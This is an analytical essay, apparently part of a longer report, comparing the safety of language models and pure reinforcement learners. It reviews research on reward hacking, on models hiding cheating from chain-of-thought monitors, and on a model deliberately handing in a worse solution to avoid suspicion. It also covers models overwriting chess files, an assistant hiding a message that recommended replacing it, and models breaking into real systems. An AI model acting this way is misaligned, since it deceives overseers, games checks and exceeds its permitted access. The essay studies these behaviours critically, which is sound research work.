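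Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as a grader's preference for one of two equivalent ways of writing a loop. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more. The results changed much less during training when the documents described conflicts between users and developers, or between either of them and an imaginary EU law. So o3 wasn't just becoming more obedient to every authority it read about. The method also worked on a model that Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, had deliberately trained to reward hack. That model's gap on one coding preference was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

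These results support Christiano on an important point. Turner is right that RL doesn't have to make a model care about reward, but in this run it made the model's behaviour depend more and more on its beliefs about reward. The experiment doesn't show whether the model valued a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else. It also doesn't show that the released version of OpenAI's o3 would break its promises this often, because that version had safety training.

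*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest why this tendency might grow. Thinking about the grader is useful in every training environment, whereas a habit such as checking for a missing bracket is useful only in some. Suppose training reinforces 101,000 successes, and for every 100 that come from a local habit, one comes from thinking about the grader:

| Training environments | Successes reinforcing each local habit | Successes reinforcing thoughts about the grader |
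|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

The total amount of training is the same, but variety has made the rarer way of thinking the most reinforced. In *Physics of RL*, making reward-seeking less likely at the start didn't prevent this if the training was varied enough. Van der Weij and colleagues predict the same effect in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a December 2026 mathematical account of such training. Both are theories, and neither shows how varied real training would have to be for this to happen.

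If they are right, developers face an awkward choice, because varying the training is both how developers make a model general and the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation. Moving the coin in a few levels taught the CoinRun agent to look for the coin, but a model that seeks a high score will go for the coin wherever its designers put it. Højmark and colleagues therefore think reward-seeking may be hard to train away.

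### Whether the reasoning stays readable

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected people to catch a dangerous agent by reading its plans. In today's models, the closest thing to a plan is the chain of thought, and reading it does catch a lot of cheating. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that a second language model could spot reward hacking much better by reading a model's reasoning than by watching only its actions and outputs. The weaker GPT-4o could monitor a model as strong as o3-mini, much as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had proposed. In a case that Højmark and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos got hold of a test's answers and handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious", so a monitor that saw only the solution might have taken it for honest work.

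OpenAI found that punishing a model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating helped when training was light, but that with heavier training the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

Google did something similar by accident. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words connected with hacking became 61% less common over the course of training, so counting them alone would have suggested success. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacks increased at the same rate as the signs, then for every 100 hacks at the start, including 11 the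 model didn't mention, there were 126 at the end, including 46 it didn't mention. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy removes the most direct pressure on models to hide things, but they sometimes leave things out even without that pressure. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a hint in the prompt could sway a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini weren't worried, because they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4.

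RL can teach models to exploit hints without admitting it in their reasoning. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues gave models questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it, and then rewarded that answer. After RL, 88% of the responses exploited the hint without admitting it. When the researchers first trained a model to acknowledge such influences, the figure was 6%. That model still followed the hints, but its reasoning usually mentioned them. The experiment suggests that developers can protect readable reasoning by training for it before RL starts.

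Models also seem to need written reasoning for difficult work. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often get past a monitor that reads its reasoning if it has a reason to, but performs worse on hard tasks when it does. This gives language models an advantage over an agent like MuZero, whose internal states never had to be understandable to people. The advantage will shrink if models learn to do more of the work without writing it down.

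### How well aligned current models seem

People who think current models are broadly well aligned can point to the behaviour of Hacker-Opus outside graded tasks, and to their own experience. Astral Codex Ten describes the view of Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable for everyday work. Both models have cheated on benchmarks many times, but Nostalgebraist has seen no elaborate deception, only irritating habits such as overconfidence and clickbait phrasing.

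Nostalgebraist's explanation is that habits carry over from training to ordinary use, but elaborate schemes don't. A model uses a clickbait phrase without thinking, but breaks into a website only after working out that this would raise its score, and in most conversations a break-in wouldn't. John Schulman suspects that models treat people like graders with loose criteria, whom they can flatter but can't hack. If so, the misbehaviour users see would be subtler than that on benchmarks.

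The laboratories' own tests are moderately encouraging. Dragan and Popa report that Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Mowshowitz calls Argon relatively well aligned by everyday measures. After finding that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that models had reached the internet. It disclosed four incidents and found no attempt at concealment, although it judged the models reckless. So serious misbehaviour of this kind looks rare, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity for it.

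Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, because a model may behave well in order to pass. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Argon decided against hijacking a compiler because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. The decision was right, but the reason for it would no longer apply if Argon thought no researcher was looking.

The hopeful view also depends on graded tasks staying separate from ordinary life. Astral Codex Ten describes this separation as only slightly reassuring, and an AGI would make it harder to maintain. A system that did most intellectual work would often be in conditions like those in which Hacker-Opus behaved worst. It would constantly encounter sales targets, customer ratings and test suites, and some of its instructions would come from managers whose approval determined whether it kept the job.

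### Two kinds of system, or a scale

Over one RL run, o3's grader gap on the promise test rose from 16 points to 78, although its pretraining and basic design stayed the same. This suggests that the safety difference depends on how much RL a system has had, rather than on which of two kinds of system it is. The language agents of 2023, which had little RL, are near one end of that scale, a pure reinforcement learner is at the other, and leading models have been moving towards the pure reinforcement learner. Byrnes's account of imitation predicts that the language model's safety advantage will shrink as developers use more RL.

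RL's effect on safety depends on the training environments as well as the amount of RL. Hacker-Opus became dangerous after training in environments that its developers had chosen because they rewarded cheating, and the same amount of RL on sound tasks might have done much less damage. Anthropic and Google both work to find and repair such environments. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes another approach, from the start-up Goodfire, which uses signals from inside a model to reward it for solving a problem in the right way. Goodfire says this sharply reduces cheating, though it has tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

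The effect of RL also depends on how the model behaved beforehand. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which RL amplifies tendencies the model already has. If an honest method and a dishonest one both succeed every time, but the model tries the honest one ten times as often, the honest one gets ten times as much reinforcement. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* finds that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates chosen examples, is an effective stage for influencing how safely Gemini behaves. Language model developers can therefore use imitation to influence which tendencies RL strengthens.

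The best remaining argument for treating a pure reinforcement learner as a separate kind of system is that it has no good behaviour from earlier training. Even after heavy training on hackable tasks, Hacker-Opus refused to help a terrorist when no grader was in view. It had learned to refuse before the hacking began, probably from a mixture of human text and safety training. An agent from Ineffable would have no such habits to fall back on if it stopped pursuing its reward or met a situation the reward had never covered. Its designers would have to produce all its good behaviour through the reward. The experiments in this section don't test whether that would work, because they all started from models that already had some good behaviour.

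## Inspection, containment and warning time

Developers can read a language model's chain of thought, even if they can't fully trust it. AlphaZero doesn't write out its reasoning, so researchers who want to find out why it chose a move have to study the numbers inside its network and the tree of moves it searched.

### Looking inside a chess network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that human players use, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They applied existing chess programs' formulas for many of these ideas to a large set of positions, then checked whether a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers gave the same values. For many ideas the sum came close, often closer than one based on the board alone. So the network had learned something like king safety without seeing any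 human games. Early in training, its value function depended mainly on which pieces each side had, and king safety and mobility became important much later.

The match was never perfect, and McGrath and colleagues point out that it shows only a correlation. A network can contain information about king safety without using it to choose a move.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined what a neural network uses to choose chess moves. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero, with its tree search switched off, using 22,500 puzzles that its network solved and a weaker network did not.

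In one puzzle, White gives up a knight and then checkmates with a rook on the square h4. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that spoiled the winning move. They ran the network on both boards, then copied its internal numbers for a single square from the changed board into the original. If copying the numbers for h4 lowers the probability the network gives the knight move, the network must have been using information about a square that matters only on White's next turn. On average, copying the numbers for the square of the later move had an effect large enough to cut a 50% probability for the right move to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the changed square and the one the first piece moves to, would have cut it only to about 37%. The researchers could also read the player's move on the next turn from the network's internal numbers with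 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

Leela's network had therefore learned to look ahead on its own, in addition to the search its programmers had written. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play. This makes inspection harder, because the search tree doesn't show the planning inside the network.

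Finding planning inside a network isn't enough to predict what the network will do. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, and they don't know exactly how the network looks ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated their tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and found that learned preferences can override its look-ahead.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

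An agent that plays better than any person may use ideas for which nobody has a formula. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, found some by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. They looked for a set of weights, v, that gave the preferred line a higher score at every step:

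v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

Here z is the list of the network's internal numbers for a position. A candidate concept was any v that satisfied this condition in many comparisons and had as few non-zero weights as possible.

The researchers tried to teach each candidate to an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the final version, and this test eliminated 97.6% of them. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because human games could account for them just as well.

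Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 (25%). After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they solved 24 of 51 new puzzles on the same concepts (47%). One grandmaster improved from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero provoked a small pawn move that weakened the black king's position, so it could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop. A grandmaster called another of its plans useful but "not natural". *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier account of the study, reports that the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

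The grandmasters' results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. This is encouraging, but the study was small and had no comparison group that practised without the lessons. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to expect strange moves.

The most hopeful result for inspecting a far more general agent is that a system trained without human data still developed ideas that people recognise or can learn. Such agents might be hard to interpret, as Silver and Sutton concede, but they probably wouldn't be completely alien.

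But chess is unusually easy to inspect. McGrath and colleagues could use formulas that programmers had refined for decades, and nobody has a formula for whether an agent is planning to deceive its user. Schut and colleagues found concepts that improved people's play but had trouble describing them in words. That would not be enough for a safety inspector, who needs to know what an agent's plan is. These researchers also never had to work out AlphaZero's goal, because its designers had made winning its only objective. Identifying the goals would be the main problem with an agent that had learned its own.

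AlphaZero's search tree is easier to read than a general agent's would be, because every position in it is a legal chess position that a player can set up on a board. MuZero's internal states are harder to read, and an agent built to Sutton's OaK design would plan with abstractions it had invented. Researchers can inspect language models with the same methods and can also read their chains of thought.

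### Why AlphaZero's single-mindedness does no harm

AlphaZero's only objective is to win, and it can act only by making legal moves. Its chess network has 4,672 outputs, each representing a move, and the program blocks any that the rules forbid. This limited set of actions makes AlphaZero safe, whatever its goal.

If someone added a 4,673rd output that changed the record of the game to show a win, the random noise in AlphaZero's search would eventually make it try this action. It would get a reward of 1, so the value function would rise, the search would choose the action more often, and the network would learn to imitate the search. Before long AlphaZero would probably do nothing else. It could not distinguish this cheating from a legitimate win, because its training treats every way of getting a reward of 1 as equally good.

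The safety organisation Palisade Research tried something similar with language models in 2025. It told them to beat the chess engine Stockfish and let them enter commands on the computer that ran the game. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that many of the models cheated, either by getting moves from a copy of Stockfish or by overwriting the game's files. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 cheated without encouragement.

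GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never cheated at first. When the researchers told them that Stockfish was exceptionally strong and "immune to confusion", they cheated more than two-thirds of the time, according to Chess.com's *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*

These models had learned from human text that chess players aren't supposed to change the position by hand. That knowledge restrained some of them until the game looked unwinnable. A pure reinforcement learner with the same access would lack this restraint unless its reward had taught it some. But training on human text clearly wasn't enough to make language models safe once they could do more than choose a move.

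The two models that cheated without encouragement had both been trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to improve their reasoning. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested whether such training makes cheating more common. They built eight situations in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording sales that didn't count. In another, an email assistant could hide a message that recommended replacing it with a better assistant.

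Each of four open models cheated more than its version from before this RL, by between 32% and 170%. R1 cheated 56% more than the model DeepSeek had trained it from. Averaged over the models, the increase was 301% on programming tasks and 43% on the others, which fits with much of the training having involved code. Part of the increase reflects greater skill, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Letting a model give up, or telling it not to exploit a particular flaw, reduced the cheating a lot but did not eliminate it.

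### Letting a reinforcement learner out

A reinforcement learner can work outside games and stay fairly well contained if its output is narrow and easy to check. AlphaProof is an example, because the Lean proof checker rejects invalid proofs. An agent that did most intellectual work would need to send messages, spend money and run programs. Its designers couldn't list every permitted action in advance, and a rule such as "don't mislead customers" is much harder to enforce in software than the rule that bishops move diagonally.

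Training agents in simulation, as Ineffable plans to do, would make training safer. An agent can crash a simulated car without hurting anyone, and it may know little about the people outside. The simulation still has to contain the agent, which OpenAI's test failed to do in the Hugging Face break-in.

Simulation offers less protection once the agent starts real work. If the simulated people couldn't be hurt or complain, the agent would have had no reason to learn to avoid harming them. It might also have learned a goal that matched the reward only in the simulation, as the CoinRun agent did. Its owners could allow it a few new actions at a time and watch what it did with them. This would catch honest mistakes and careless cheating, but it would work less well against an agent that behaved itself until it had the actions it needed.

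### Weaknesses that ordinary games don't reveal

An agent can also fail because it isn't as good as it looks. KataGo is an open-source Go program, far stronger than any human, that learned mainly through self-play using a method similar to AlphaZero's. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

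The first version of the attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo. The attack stopped working when Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing too early.

A second opponent, trained against the repaired version of KataGo, lured it into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the stones.

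The new opponent won 97.3% of its games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which is easily enough to make KataGo superhuman. With 10 million simulations per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of the time. Yet the opponent lost to human amateurs, because it was bad at Go apart from exploiting this one mistake.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying the opponent's games. Without a computer's help, he won over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine free moves, a handicap with which a human professional should beat anyone.

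KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with these rings. The original opponent then lost all 50 games against an updated version that ran just 32 simulations per move. But after more training, the opponent won 47% of games against the same version running 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a new trick and KataGo learned to stop it. The other replaced its convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different design that might not share the weakness. A newly trained attacker got past each defence, even when the defender ran 65,536 simulations per move:

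| Defence | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| Practice on positions with rings | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different kind of network | 78% |

All three attackers used some form of the ring trick, which people easily learn to avoid. The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack, and stopping any one known attacker took little compute. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that meets only copies of itself may never explore positions that its copies don't create. They suggest that Go programs might benefit from methods like AlphaStar's league, which was meant to solve this kind of problem by using specialist exploiters.

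As far as Wang and colleagues know, professionals had used KataGo for years without discovering the weakness. Ordinary testing can therefore miss a serious fault even in a game with simple rules and a clear winner. Relying on such testing would be riskier in the real world, where an agent could do almost anything and nobody can reproduce every situation it will meet.

An agent could also exploit its reward. If it trained against the reward network Silver and Sutton propose, it would, much like KataGo's attacker, have plenty of time to find inputs that the network misjudges. Updating the network would stop the tricks that people had noticed, but the agent might find variations, as the attackers did. Language models trained with a learned grader have the same problem, so this isn't a reason to prefer either kind of system.

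### How much warning people would get

Inspection and testing take time, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version that beat Lee Sedol after 36 hours of training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took this as evidence about how suddenly AGI might arrive. He had earlier debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether one AI project could quickly become more capable than the rest of the world, an event they called "foom".

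In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson, AI would improve slowly because it would need a lot of accumulated human knowledge and many specialised parts from different companies. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better than its predecessor. It also had a simpler design and was built by a single laboratory.

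Computer Go went from never having seriously challenged a professional to far surpassing all of them in about two years. Yudkowsky had expected the fastest gains to come from AI that improved itself, but people achieved this rapid progress just by improving and simplifying the design. He acknowledged that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI and that Go is a closed system. An opponent could still argue that the real world contains facts that are slow to learn, but Yudkowsky thought it would be dangerous to rely on that.

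Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, powerful tool. Computer scientists already had many tools that are superhuman at what they do, such as methods for sorting lists. Most real problems require complicated combinations of tools, and he expected an AI that could do everything in the economy to require one too. Finding another tool was therefore, in his view, little evidence about whether some last tool would let its inventors overtake everyone else. He estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

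Hanson was right that success at one game is weak evidence about a whole economy. The 36 hours also partly reflect how much hardware DeepMind had. But his argument depended on general systems being complicated, and in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* he says that single innovations that make a big difference to a system's performance, or faster automation of jobs in the United States, would count against it.

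Language models have since provided better evidence than Go could. One fairly simple kind of network, trained to predict text and then improved with RL, can write programs, prove theorems and control robots. This counts heavily against Hanson's view that breadth requires a complicated collection of parts, and his estimate of centuries now looks far too long. Yudkowsky later wrote that he was unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity general systems needed.

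However, no project has left the others far behind, as he had feared one might. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have models that do well on ARC-AGI-3, for example. Yudkowsky also came to think it more plausible that AI could spend some time at interesting levels below superintelligence. That would give people a chance to study systems that were capable but not yet overwhelming.

Governments may have little time to respond, given how quickly scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose during 2026. Progress is gradual in the sense that companies release one model after another, but a government that took a year to respond to one model would face a very different system by then.

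A pure reinforcement learner might give less warning than that, especially in simulation. It could be useless for most of its training and then improve quickly once it began to earn rewards.

Developers can also get more warning by testing at set amounts of training rather than on set dates. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run. Testing it after every 100,000 games would have meant 49 tests, about one every hour and a half, and DeepMind could have paused the run after any worrying result. However, a laboratory racing its competitors might not want to pause, and an agent that understood the tests might hide some of its abilities.

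Outsiders learn about the risks mainly from systems that companies release. More than a year before the break-in at Hugging Face, Palisade's chess experiment publicly showed that language models would tamper with a test to get the result they had been asked for. That warning didn't prevent the break-in, but it gave researchers something to study. Ineffable has published no results, so outsiders can't learn from weaker versions of its agents.
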